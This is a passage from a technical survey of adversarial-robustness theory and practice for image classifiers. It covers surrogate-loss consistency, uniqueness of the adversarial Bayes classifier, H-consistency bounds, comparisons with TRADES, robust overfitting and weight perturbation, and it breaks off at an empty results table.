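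f(x) = (distance to the negative class − distance to the positive class) / 2r.

At a positive example the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1. Moving the input by ε changes each distance by at most ε and the score by at most ε/r. If r is larger than ε, the worst margin is at least 1 − ε/r, which is positive. Multiplying f by a large enough constant brings the worst-case loss arbitrarily close to zero, for any φ that tends to zero.

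As before, the surrogate risk gives an upper bound on the robust error. For any loss with φ(0) > 0, it is

R_rob(f) ≤ R̃_φ(f) / φ(0).

Frank proved in 2025 that this bounds the excess error whenever the lowest robust error is zero, because the lowest surrogate risk is then zero too. Every loss that is consistent without an attacker has φ(0) > 0, so it is also adversarially consistent on such data. The same argument works for multiclass cross-entropy, using the earlier bound with ln 2.

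### Uniqueness up to degeneracy

If the classes overlap or lie too close together, the answer depends on the adversarial Bayes classifiers, which are the classifiers with the lowest possible robust error. There may be several. Two of them are equivalent up to degeneracy if one can relabel the inputs on which they disagree in any way without raising the robust error. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if every two of them are equivalent in this sense.

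Frank's 2024 theorem covers distributions with a density, which give zero probability to any set of zero volume. For these distributions, a convex loss that is consistent without an attacker is adversarially consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The same holds for non-convex losses with C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0), such as the unshifted sigmoid.

*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives an example in which two classifiers disagree without affecting robust error. Negative examples make up 10% of the data and are spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. Positive examples fill the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. At ε = 0.15, the attacker can move every negative example out of the stretch from −0.1 to 0.1 but can't move any positive example into it. A classifier that always answers positive and one that labels only this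 stretch negative therefore both have a robust error of 10%, although their natural errors are 10% and 6%, respectively.

The disagreement is harmful in the earlier example of two identical classes. Both constant classifiers are optimal there, but a classifier that mixes the two labels can have a robust error of 1.

For distributions with a density and ε > 0, Frank proved that uniqueness holds exactly when some optimal attack creates no ties, meaning that the attacked input has zero probability of being one where both labels are equally likely. This explains the link with consistent convex losses, whose near-optimal scores can lie close to zero only at ties.

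### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose the two classes are equally common and normally distributed, with standard deviation 1 and means −1 and 1. The best attack moves every example by ε towards the other class.

| ε | Centres after the attack | Lowest robust error | Optimal classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 and 1 | 15.9% | Positive above 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 30.9% | Positive above 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 and 0.1 | 46.0% | Positive above 0 |
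| 1 | Both 0 | 50% | Positive above 0; always positive; always negative |
| Above 1 | Both 0 | 50% | Always positive; always negative |

When ε is below 1, the shifted curves cross only at zero. That point has zero probability, so the optimal classifier is unique and convex losses are consistent. When ε is at least 1, the attacker can make the two classes coincide. Both constant classifiers are then optimal, and convex losses are inconsistent, as they are for identical classes.

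The failure depends on an exact balance between the classes. If 60% of the examples are positive, the merged data at ε = 1 have a positive label 60% of the time everywhere, so always answering positive is the only optimal choice. Frank observes that with unequal class sizes, uniqueness often fails at only a few values of ε. This doesn't help with benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, whose classes are balanced.

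This example extends to any number of dimensions. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* that, for two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance and centres μ and −μ, an optimal attack shifts every point in a class by the same vector and a linear classifier is optimal. If the features are independent with variance 1, an ℓ∞ attacker reduces each coordinate of μ by ε, or to zero if it is smaller than ε. For example, ε = 0.5 reduces μ = (1, 0.3) to (0.5, 0), and the lowest robust error is again 30.9%. By the criterion about ties, uniqueness holds until ε reaches the largest coordinate of μ.

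With equal means and different variances, the classes never coincide. Let both classes be centred at 0 and equally common, with standard deviation 1 for the positive class and 2 for the negative. The optimal classifier answers positive between −b and b. To find b, consider a slightly wider interval. It exposes more negative examples to attack, at a distance b + ε from the centre, and protects more positive ones, at b − ε. At the optimum the two effects balance:

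p₀(b + ε) = p₁(b − ε),

where p₀ and p₁ are the densities of the negative and positive classes, each weighted by how common the class is. This gives b = 1.36 without an attacker, 2.35 at ε = 0.5 and 3.57 at ε = 1. The robust error rises from 33.9% to 45.5% and then 49.4%, but it never reaches 50%, because far enough from the centre the wider class always dominates. Uniqueness therefore holds at every ε.

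Frank states this result for any class sizes for which the narrower class has the higher peak, which is too broad. If the narrower class makes up only 40% of the data, its peak is still higher, but at ε = 0.5 the interval from Frank's formula has a robust error of 53%, while always answering negative has one of 40%. The two classifiers tie at some radius below ε = 0.5, and uniqueness fails at that radius.

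### A distribution on which convex losses always fail

Uniqueness can also fail at every positive ε, however small. In another of Frank's examples, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the label is positive with probability 1/4 to the left of zero and 3/4 to the right. Without an attacker, the only optimal classifier has its threshold at zero. With ε up to 1/3, any threshold between −ε and ε is optimal. Moving the threshold to the right within this range exposes more positive examples to attack but protects as many negative ones, because positive examples are as dense to the right of zero as negative examples are to the left.

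At ε = 0.1, the lowest robust error is 32.5%. Consider a function that assigns a suitable positive score to inputs above 0.1 and the opposite score to inputs below −0.1. Between these values, its score is 1/n to the left of zero and −1/n to the right, so the signs are reversed. As n grows, its surrogate risk approaches the minimum for the hinge and logistic losses, but its robust error stays at 40%.

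No input here is close to a tie before the attack, since η differs from 1/2 by at least 1/4 everywhere. This satisfies Massart's noise condition, which requires the difference to be at least some fixed a > 0. The attacker creates the ties by moving positive examples left and negative examples right until they meet.

### The withdrawn preprint

In an earlier preprint, *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) claimed a much stronger result, that for distributions with a density, every loss that is consistent without an attacker is also adversarially consistent. They withdrew the paper in May 2023, noting an error in its main theorem, Theorem 7. The example they later published, of two identical classes spread evenly over a ball, has a density and contradicts the theorem.

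The note doesn't identify the faulty step, but the proof has a gap. It shows that a minimising sequence becomes optimal on the attacked data, which is the learner's condition from the minimax argument. It then concludes, without establishing the attacker's condition, that the sequence minimises the robust error. Frank's 2024 theorem covers the same distributions and adds the uniqueness requirement.

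### Linear bounds on the robust error

Consistency gives no rate. Frank supplied rates in 2025, in the form of bounds on the excess robust error by the excess surrogate risk. The main linear bound assumes that some attack that is optimal for the surrogate leaves η at least a away from 1/2, except on a set of zero probability. It states that

R_rob(f) − R*_rob ≤ 2.62 · ( R̃_φ(f) − R̃*_φ ) / ( φ(0) − C*_φ(1/2 − a) ).

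For adversarially consistent losses, C*_φ(1/2) is below φ(0), so one can set a = 0 and the bound holds for every distribution. The full constant is 11.3 for the sigmoid loss shifted by 1 and 5.2 for the ρ-margin loss. The general bound is not tight, since the direct argument for the ρ-margin loss gives a constant of 1.

A convex loss requires a > 0. If a = 0.4, every attacked input has a label that is at least 90% predictable. For the base-2 logistic loss, C*_φ(0.1) = 0.469, so the constant without an attacker is 1/(1 − 0.469), or about 1.9. With an attacker, the constant is multiplied by 2.62, which raises it to 4.9.

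| Noise margin a | C*_φ(1/2 − a) | Constant without an attacker | Constant with an attacker | Excess robust error allowed at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.469 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.811 | 5.3 | 13.9 | 27.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.971 | 34.4 | 90.1 | No limit |

The factor is exactly (3 + √5)/2. The proof of this bound, like the consistency proof, treats scores near zero separately from larger ones. Frank chose the cutoff to balance the two cases, and notes that the resulting constant may not be the best possible.

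The noise condition applies to the attacked data, not to the original data. Suppose the two halves of the previous example are separated by a gap of 2δ, with the same label probabilities. For ε up to δ, an optimal attack leaves the data unchanged, because no attack can increase the loss of a classifier with a constant score on each side. The condition then holds with a = 1/4, and convex losses have a linear rate. When ε exceeds δ, the attacker can again move examples from the two sides to the same point, and the guarantee no longer holds. It is an open question which properties of the original data ensure the condition in general.

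### The bound when ties are only approached

For the Gaussian classes with different means, no positive a works. The attacked data have a tie at zero, and inputs near zero come arbitrarily close to one. Frank's third bound covers such cases. Let H(z) be the probability that η on the attacked data is within z of 1/2, or the smallest concave function above that probability if it is not concave itself. Write E for the excess surrogate risk and s = ψ⁻¹(E/6), using the ψ-transform from ordinary classification. For small E,

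R_rob(f) − R*_rob ≤ 6 ( s + √( −2e · H(s) · ln 2H(s) ) ).

The right-hand side goes to zero as E does whenever uniqueness holds, but it falls more slowly when the attack places more probability near ties.

The bound is very weak in practice. With centres at −1 and 1, a standard deviation of √2 and ε = 0.5, H(z) is about 4.2z near zero. If training brings the hinge loss within 0.0001 of its minimum, the bound still allows an excess robust error of 35%. For the logistic loss, it allows 56% even when the loss is within 0.00000001 of its minimum. Part of the difference between the two losses comes from ordinary classification, where smooth, strictly convex losses have at best a square-root rate in general. Frank attributes the 6 inside ψ⁻¹ to the method of proof and leaves open how far one could improve the bounds.

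### What image datasets can show

The guarantee is strongest in the separated case, which appears to include standard image datasets. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual ε, as they give it | 2ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
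|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

They first removed a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images, including three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN. On CIFAR-10, balls around training images from different classes do not meet until the radius reaches about 27/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. On MNIST, the balls stay separate even at the larger radius of 0.3.

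Cross-entropy is therefore consistent on the training set: as a network's true worst-case loss on these images approaches zero, so does its robust error. The low robust accuracy of trained networks on CIFAR-10 test images can't be due to inconsistency on the training set.

The measurements are less informative about the distribution the images come from. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the classes may come closer together in unlimited data, but argue that images that close must be rare. The ℓ∞ distance is also a crude measure of how different two images are, because it is the largest difference at any single pixel. One bright pixel can put two otherwise identical images far apart, and *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) points out that the distance between two images is nearly always close to 1.

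Separation in pixel values also doesn't guarantee that a label stays correct throughout the ball. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that standard attacks on CIFAR-10 produce some images that no longer fit their original label. Its human study had only three participants, so the share of such images is uncertain. The distance between classes doesn't indicate which radius to train with either. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a training radius less than a fifth of the one based on class distance.

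Even when balls overlap, one can compute the lowest robust error of a finite dataset. Bhagoji and colleagues match positive images with negative ones less than 2ε away. Any classifier must fail on at least one image in each pair, and the largest possible matching gives the exact minimum error when the two classes are the same size. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) gives the corresponding formula for whole distributions, ½(1 − D), where D is the share of probability that one cannot match in this way. If D is zero, no classifier beats chance and both constant classifiers are optimal, so the optimal classifier is not unique.

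With more than two classes, the lowest possible robust error depends on more than which pairs of examples have overlapping balls. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) consider three equally likely examples from different classes. If every two of their balls overlap but no point lies in all three, a classifier that may randomise its answers can achieve a robust error of 1/2. If all three balls share a point, the minimum is 2/3. Their general method is a linear programme with a constraint for every set of examples from different classes whose balls share a point. This programme can become too large to solve.

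These calculations give the lowest error but don't show whether the optimal classifier is unique. In one dimension, Frank's results make it possible to check this by hand. Every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent up to degeneracy to a set of intervals longer than 2ε, with gaps longer than 2ε between them. The endpoints satisfy balance equations like the one for b, so one can list the candidates and compare their errors. In higher dimensions the boundary is a surface instead of a few points. Frank's main result on its shape is that one can choose an equivalent classifier whose positive region is a union of balls of radius ε, which leaves far too many candidates to list for an image with 3,072 values. The alternative is to look for ties under an optimal attack, but that requires the true densities of both classes, which are unknown for photographs. Stored images have no density because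 their pixel values are whole numbers, so the theorem applies to them only as an idealisation.

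## Guarantees for restricted model classes

The consistency theorem lets the learner choose any measurable function, but a network with a fixed architecture can represent only some of them. H denotes the set of functions available to the learner, and R̃*(H) and R*_rob(H) denote the lowest surrogate risk and the lowest robust error over H. A surrogate is H-consistent if, for every data distribution, every sequence of functions in H whose surrogate risk approaches R̃*(H) also has a robust error that approaches R*_rob(H). This limit may be far above the lowest robust error over all measurable functions.

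A loss can be consistent over all functions and still fail this test. This example adapts one that Awasthi and colleagues used against TRADES in 2023. Two positive inputs lie at (0, 0.109) and (0.994, 0.109), and two negative inputs at the opposite points, (0, −0.109) and (−0.994, −0.109). All four are equally common, and ε = 0.1 under the ℓ2 norm. H contains the linear scores w·x with ‖w‖₂ = 1, so the worst-case margin is y w·x − 0.1. The loss is the supremum-based ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1, which is adversarially consistent over all measurable functions.

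| Weight vector w | Worst margin, inner pair | Worst margin, outer pair | Average loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0% |
| (0.994, 0.109) | −0.088 | 0.900 | 0.55 | 50% |

The second vector has the lowest loss in H, and every vector with zero robust error has a loss above 0.80. Minimizing the loss therefore yields a large margin on the outer pair, even though the inner pair is not robustly classified.

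### Why every continuous loss fails on unit-length linear functions

The four points also give a short proof of the 2021 result of Awasthi and colleagues that no continuous, non-increasing loss φ gives a consistent supremum-based surrogate for this linear class. With inputs of length at most 1, no worst margin exceeds 1 − ε, so there are two cases:

- If φ(1 − ε) is below φ(0), lower the height of the points from 0.109 towards ε, keeping the outer pair at length 1. A classifier with zero robust error must then have an almost vertical weight vector, so all its worst margins are close to zero and its loss is close to φ(0). A weight vector that points at the outer positive input has a loss of only φ(1 − ε) on the outer pair. If the outer pair is common enough, this vector has the lower average loss, although it fails on the inner pair.
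- If φ(1 − ε) equals φ(0), the loss is flat over all the positive worst margins that H can reach. Put all the data on one positive input. Weight vectors with a worst margin of −1/n there have a loss that approaches the minimum, by continuity, but their robust error is always 1.

The published proof is different and has a gap. It spreads the inputs around a circle and shows that a consistent margin loss without a supremum must satisfy φ(−ε) = φ(ε). It then assumes the same equality at every other margin, but the construction uses a different distribution for each radius, so a fixed ε gives only the one equality. For a supremum-based loss, the equality becomes φ(−2ε) = φ(0). The ρ-margin loss satisfies this, so the circle alone doesn't rule it out, although the four points do.

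### TRADES on the same four points

The two-class TRADES loss fails in the same way. With the logistic loss and λ = 1, the weight vector that minimizes it is about 80° away from (0, 1) and again has a robust error of 50%. Awasthi and colleagues proved that it fails for every λ by putting nearly all the data on the outer pair. They also gave a second example, with inputs around a circle and some noisy labels, in which no linear classifier has zero robust error and minimizing the TRADES loss does not give the best linear classifier.

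The paper's proposed loss adds a penalty for how far the margin can fall inside the ball. It finds the best classifier in both examples, but only because ρ is chosen to suit the data (0.109 in the first and 0.3 in the second). For linear functions of length 1, the margin always falls by ε, so the penalty is constant and minimizing the loss is the same as minimizing the ordinary ρ-margin loss on unperturbed inputs. With ρ = 1, minimizing it also gives a robust error of 50% on the four equally common points.

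The counterexample depends heavily on the fixed length of w. If the learner may use w = (0, k) for any k, the inner and outer worst margins are both 0.009k. The ρ-margin loss reaches zero once k exceeds about 111, and the TRADES loss tends to zero as k grows. Any robust error keeps both losses away from zero, so minimising either loss then leads to zero robust error. Neural networks can usually enlarge their scores in this way, although weight decay discourages it. The example therefore rules out a general guarantee for TRADES, but it is weak evidence about TRADES on deep networks.

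### H-consistency bounds and the minimisability gap

H-consistency concerns the limit, and training never reaches it. An H-consistency bound is an inequality

R_rob(h) − R*_rob(H) ≤ Γ( R̃(h) − R̃*(H) ) for every h in H,

where Γ never decreases. It is useful if Γ(t) is small when t is small.

To prove such bounds, one compares losses at a single input and then averages. The average of the separate minima can be lower than anything one function achieves, and the minimisability gap measures the difference:

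M(H) = R*(H) − E[ lowest conditional risk at X over h in H ].

Without an attacker, the gap is zero for the usual losses when H contains all measurable functions. With an attacker it can be positive even then: for the robust error, it is 1/2 in the earlier example with opposite labels at 0 and 1. Most of the known bounds have the form

R_rob(h) − R*_rob(H) + M_rob(H) ≤ K · ( R̃(h) − R̃*(H) + M̃(H) ),

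where M_rob and M̃ are the gaps for the robust error and the surrogate. If the gaps don't cancel, the bound allows some excess robust error even when h minimises the surrogate exactly.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, a thesis that collects and extends this work, gives the constant for the supremum-based ρ-margin loss with two classes. For linear functions w·x + b with |b| at most B, the constant is K = ρ/min(B, ρ). The bias b matters because w·x is close to zero near x = 0, so only b can give an input there a score of ρ. With B = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the constant is 2. With B = 0, as in the four-point example, there is no bound. For networks with one hidden layer, the thesis replaces B with ΛB, where Λ limits the total size of the output weights.

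### Convex and sigmoid losses have no useful bound

For supremum-based convex and sigmoid losses, the same thesis proves that Γ(t) must be at least 1/2 for every t. The theorem assumes that H contains the zero function and that, for some input x, one function in H is positive throughout the ball around x and another is negative throughout it. If all the data lie at x and both labels are equally likely, the zero function minimises the surrogate but counts as an error for both labels, so its robust error is 1, while the best is 1/2. Hence Γ(0) ≥ 1/2, and since Γ is non-decreasing, the bound holds for every t.

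This proof counts a score of zero as wrong. If a zero score instead predicts the positive class, Γ(t) ≥ 1/2 still holds for every positive t, by the earlier argument using networks that change sign inside the ball while their scores shrink to zero. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that adversarial cross-entropy, the loss in PGD training, has no H-consistency guarantee either, because it reduces to the logistic loss when only two classes occur.

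If the labels are less noisy, a bound exists. Under Massart's condition, where η differs from 1/2 by at least a everywhere, the thesis gives the hinge loss a constant of (1 + 2a)/(4a), provided that scores can reach 1. This is compatible with Frank's example, in which convex losses fail even though the label probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4 (so a = 1/4), because the bound includes the gap. At ε = 0.1, the lowest hinge risk over all functions is 0.65 and the average of the separate minima is 0.50, so the gap is 0.15. With a constant of 1.5, the same inequality over all functions allows a robust error of up to 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.15 = 47.5% at the surrogate's minimum. The bad functions in Frank's example have a robust error of 40%, which is within this limit but above the lowest possible error of 32.5%.

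### A bound for several classes

In 2023, Awasthi and colleagues extended the ρ-margin result to c classes. Write h_j for the score of class j and Φ_ρ for the ρ-margin loss. Their loss adds up one term for each wrong class and takes the worst point in the ball:

sup over x′ of Σ_{j≠y} Φ_ρ( h_y(x′) − h_j(x′) ).

The theorem sets two conditions on H:

- Symmetry: the score functions of all classes come from the same family, chosen independently, and the family offers at least two values at each input.
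- Local ρ-consistency: for each x, some h in H ranks the classes in the same order throughout the ball, with finite scores that are always at least ρ apart.

Then, for every h in H and every distribution,

R_rob(h) − R*_rob(H) ≤ R_sum(h) − R*_sum(H) + M_sum(H) − M_rob(H),

where R_sum is the average of the loss above.

The proof starts with a single input, whose class probabilities are sorted in decreasing order, p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p_c. A function that ranks the classes by probability, with gaps of at least ρ, has a loss of 0 if the label is the most probable class, 1 if it is the second most probable, and so on. Its expected loss is p₂ + 2p₃ + … + (c − 1)p_c. By the rearrangement inequality, no other ranking has a lower expected loss. If h predicts a less probable class, or its prediction changes inside the ball, the expected loss rises by at least as much as the conditional robust error does.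 Averaging over inputs gives the theorem.

With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the lowest expected loss is 0.5 and the lowest robust error is 0.4. If the labels have no noise, both are zero, and the theorem reduces to R_rob(h) ≤ R_sum(h). This inequality already follows from the loss being at least 1 whenever the ball contains an error. Adversarial cross-entropy has the same kind of bound, with a factor of 1/ln 2, so on noise-free data the theorem gives the new loss no advantage in principle over PGD training.

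The conditions on H are also very weak. A network satisfies them if its output biases can be far enough apart, since it can set its other weights to zero and give constant scores. Even a model class that contains only constant scores satisfies them, and for such a class the gap can make the bound useless. With ten equally common labels and no label noise, every constant classifier with a strict ranking has a robust error of 90%, and the lowest average loss is 4.5, the mean of the integers from 0 to 9. The gap is 4.5 for the surrogate loss and 0.9 for the robust error, so even when the surrogate loss is exactly minimized, the bound allows an excess robust error of 4.5 − 0.9 = 3.6, although no error can exceed 1.

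Awasthi and colleagues argue that the gaps vanish in common cases, because networks can reach 100% robust accuracy when trained on the training and test images together. A network that fits those images robustly with large margins has a small gap on them, but this doesn't show that the gap is small on the distribution the images come from. The thesis says one cannot hope to estimate the gap.

### Smooth adversarial losses

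The ρ-margin loss is flat for negative margins, so Awasthi and colleagues replaced it with an upper bound that is easier to train on. If a non-increasing loss Φ has a slope of at most μ in size, then for any ν ≥ μ

sup Φ(y f(x′)) ≤ Φ(y f(x)) + ν · ( y f(x) − smallest y f(x′) in the ball ).

The right side is the smooth adversarial loss. For the linear classifier with a margin of 1.5 at x and a worst-case margin of 0.6, the supremum-based hinge loss is 0.40, and the smooth loss with ν = 1 is 0 + 0.9 = 0.90.

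With c classes, let Δ(x) be the list of the c − 1 differences between the true class's score and the others. The smooth loss is

Σ_{j≠y} Φ( h_y(x) − h_j(x) ) + ν · sup over x′ of ‖Δ(x′) − Δ(x)‖₂.

The derivation now requires ν ≥ μ√(c − 1), because the sum of c − 1 changes can be √(c − 1) times their Euclidean length. Training on this loss, called PSAL, resembles adversarial logit pairing, except that the attack maximises the pairing term, as in TRADES.

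Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, built a similar loss from the comp-sum family,

g_τ( Σ_{j≠y} e^(h_j − h_y) ), with g_τ(u) = ((1 + u)^(1−τ) − 1)/(1 − τ),

and g₁(u) = ln(1 + u). Setting τ = 1 gives cross-entropy, τ = 0 the sum of exponentials, and τ = 2 the mean absolute error, 1 − p_y. The smooth adversarial version divides the scores by ρ in this first term and adds the same penalty, with ν ≥ √(c − 1)/ρ. For the image with probabilities (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) at x and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) at x′, the score differences fall from 1.67 and 2.77 to 0.22 and 1.61. The penalty at x′ is therefore 1.86, and with τ = ρ = ν = 1 the loss is 0.22 + 1.86 = 2.08.

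Their bound multiplies the excess surrogate loss by g_τ(1) when it should divide by g_τ(1). Suppose all the data are at one input with a positive label, and a classifier gets it wrong by a wide margin. With τ = 1, the classifier's comp-sum ρ-margin loss is ln 2 and its robust error is 1, but the printed bound would limit that error to (ln 2)², or about 0.48.

Neither smooth loss has an H-consistency bound in the sense defined above. In both papers, the right side of the bound takes the smooth loss of h and subtracts the lowest value of the supremum-based ρ-margin loss rather than the smooth loss's own minimum, which can be larger. With the logistic Φ, the smooth loss fails on the earlier example of two identical classes, just as ordinary adversarial training does, because the penalty for the functions f_n is at most 2ν/n, which goes to zero as n grows.

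### Experiments against TRADES

Both papers compared their losses with a tuned version of TRADES from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020). All the networks were wide residual networks with a smooth activation function and averaged weights. They were trained against ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255, without extra or generated data. The table gives natural accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation of the AutoAttack accuracy.

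| Dataset and network | TRADES | PSAL | Smooth comp-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33 / 55.19 ± 0.23 | 86.07 / 55.66 ± 0.16 | 84.50 / 55.79 ± 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21 / 56.70 ± 0.14 | 86.71 / 57.13 ± 0.18 | 85.59 / 57.41 ± 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34 / 57.05 ± 0.17 | 86.63 / 57.46 ± 0.12 | 86.16 / 57.77 ± 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56 / 29.93 ± 0.14 | 62.25 / 30.63 ± 0.10 | 63.10 / 31.05 ± 0.15 |
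| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03 / 57.84 ± 0.19 | 94.31 / 58.08 ± 0.15 | 93.98 / 58.13 ± 0.12 |

Robust accuracy rises in every row, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, and natural accuracy rises by 0.2 to 2.5. The robust gains are probably real on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where they exceed the sum of the standard deviations, but they don't exceed it on SVHN. The gains were larger under a 40-step PGD attack on the margin. On SVHN, PSAL beat TRADES by 2.1 points under that attack but by only 0.2 under AutoAttack, so the new loss may make PGD less effective.

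The guarantee doesn't explain these gains well, because the losses used in training don't meet its conditions. On CIFAR-10, both methods used ρ = ν = 1, but with ten classes the derivation needs ν ≥ 3. On CIFAR-100, PSAL used ρ = 0.3 and ν = 6, but the derivation needs ν to be at least about 33. Awasthi and colleagues also squared the norm in the penalty. They justify this by an equivalence for convex problems, but training a deep network is not a convex problem, and squaring lowers the penalty on any change with norm below 1.

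Tuning could account for part of the difference. The PSAL models were trained for 800 epochs and the comp-sum models for 400, yet both papers report the same results for TRADES, so in at least one paper TRADES may have been trained for a different number of epochs than the loss it was compared with. For CIFAR-100, Awasthi and colleagues also changed Φ, ρ, ν and the learning rate for their own loss but kept the published settings for TRADES.

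The form of the penalty is another possible explanation. Mao and colleagues used τ = 0.4 but report similar results with τ = 1, where the clean term is cross-entropy, as in TRADES. The main remaining difference in the loss is that the penalty measures changes in scores instead of the KL divergence between probabilities. Their experiments without an attacker also suggest that ease of optimisation can matter more than the form of a bound. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy reached 70.9% accuracy and the mean absolute error 9.0%, even though cross-entropy has only a square-root bound and the mean absolute error has a linear one, with a constant that grows with the number of classes. A direct test of the guarantee would be to train the same smooth loss with ν below and above the required value, and to tune TRADES equally.

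## Training failures and the measurement of robustness

Consistency theory doesn't account for the limits of real attacks and finite training sets, which allow failures that no surrogate loss rules out. A network can resist attacks on its training images but not on new ones. It can learn to resist only the attack used in training. It can also look robust when it isn't, because the attack that researchers test it with fails.

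### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, people usually train for as long as they can, because test performance tends to keep improving even after the network fits every training image. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and then fell to 48.6%, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. The same thing happened on every dataset they tried:

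| Dataset | ℓ∞, best | ℓ∞, final | ℓ2, best | ℓ2, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

By the end of adversarial training, robust accuracy is much higher on training images than on test images. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) trained a smaller residual network for 200 epochs. Under PGD attack, it classified 84% of the training images correctly but only 43% of the test images. In ordinary training, the corresponding gap in natural accuracy is below ten points.

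Nobody has fully explained robust overfitting. Its timing suggests the learning rate as a cause, but smoother learning-rate schedules only made robustness decline more gradually and lowered its peak. Larger networks were more robust both at their peak and at the end of training, but their robustness also declined. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links the decline to the network losing features that several classes share.

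The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 training set and got 53.1% robust accuracy this way, compared with 53.3% when they chose the checkpoint on the test set. Other common remedies did worse when training ran to the end. Weight penalties gave 44.8% to 47.0%, masking random squares of each image gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%.

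Early stopping also changes the comparison between losses. TRADES overfits too, and in the same study its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end of training. Under the 20-step attack that Zhang and colleagues used, PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7%, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Both figures come from checkpoints chosen on the test set, but the validation experiment suggests that this raises them only a little.

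### Averaging and perturbing the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy, w̄, of the weights w, and after each update sets it to 0.9995w̄ + 0.0005w. At a batch size of 128 on CIFAR-10, this average mostly reflects about the last five epochs. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared PGD training with and without averaging on a ResNet-18. With averaging, accuracy was 50.5% under AutoAttack and 82.4% on natural images. Without it, the figures were 44.3% and 85.4%. Both networks used early stopping on a validation set, so averaging seems to add a good deal of robustness beyond what early stopping provides. Some of the six-point difference under AutoAttack may come from label smoothing, because the paper doesn't make clear whether the network without averaging used it.

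Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights during training as well as the images. Its objective is

min over w of max over v of (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ᵢ of L(w + v, x′ᵢ, yᵢ), with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ in every layer l.

Here v is a change to the weights that all the images share, x′ᵢ stays in the ball around xᵢ, and γ sets how far v may go. The limit is relative because a ReLU network computes the same function if one multiplies a layer's weights by 10 and divides the next layer's by 10. Each update takes three steps:

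1. Attack the images with PGD, as usual.
2. Take one gradient step on v that raises the average loss on the attacked images.
3. Compute the gradient at w + v and apply the update to w.

With ten-step PGD, this takes 12 forward-backward passes per image instead of 11.

AWP's objective favours flat minima. Suppose the adversarial loss is 0.10 + 50v² near one minimum and 0.20 + 5v² near another, where v is the change in the weights. The first minimum is better under ordinary training, which uses the loss at v = 0. But if v can reach 0.1, the worst losses are 0.60 and 0.25, so the second is better under AWP. Wu and colleagues aimed for flatness because the loss around the weights became sharper as robust overfitting set in, and because TRADES, MART and early stopping all led to flatter minima than plain PGD training. Flatness alone doesn't ensure the best robustness, though. Early stopping gave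 the flattest minimum but not the most robust network, because training ended when the network withstood attacks on only about 60% of the training images.

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that most of AWP's gain comes from preventing robust overfitting. Much of that gain therefore overlaps with the benefit of early stopping. Small weight perturbations also improved the best checkpoint somewhat, but large ones made it worse.

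### Free and fast adversarial training

The other training failure comes from attempts to reduce the computation adversarial training requires. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. It repeats each batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up. Fast adversarial training replaces PGD with one FGSM step. The best-known version, FGSM-RS, starts from a random point in the ball.

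Pan and Yao trained more than 20 such methods under the same conditions, three times each. These are some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Main change | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
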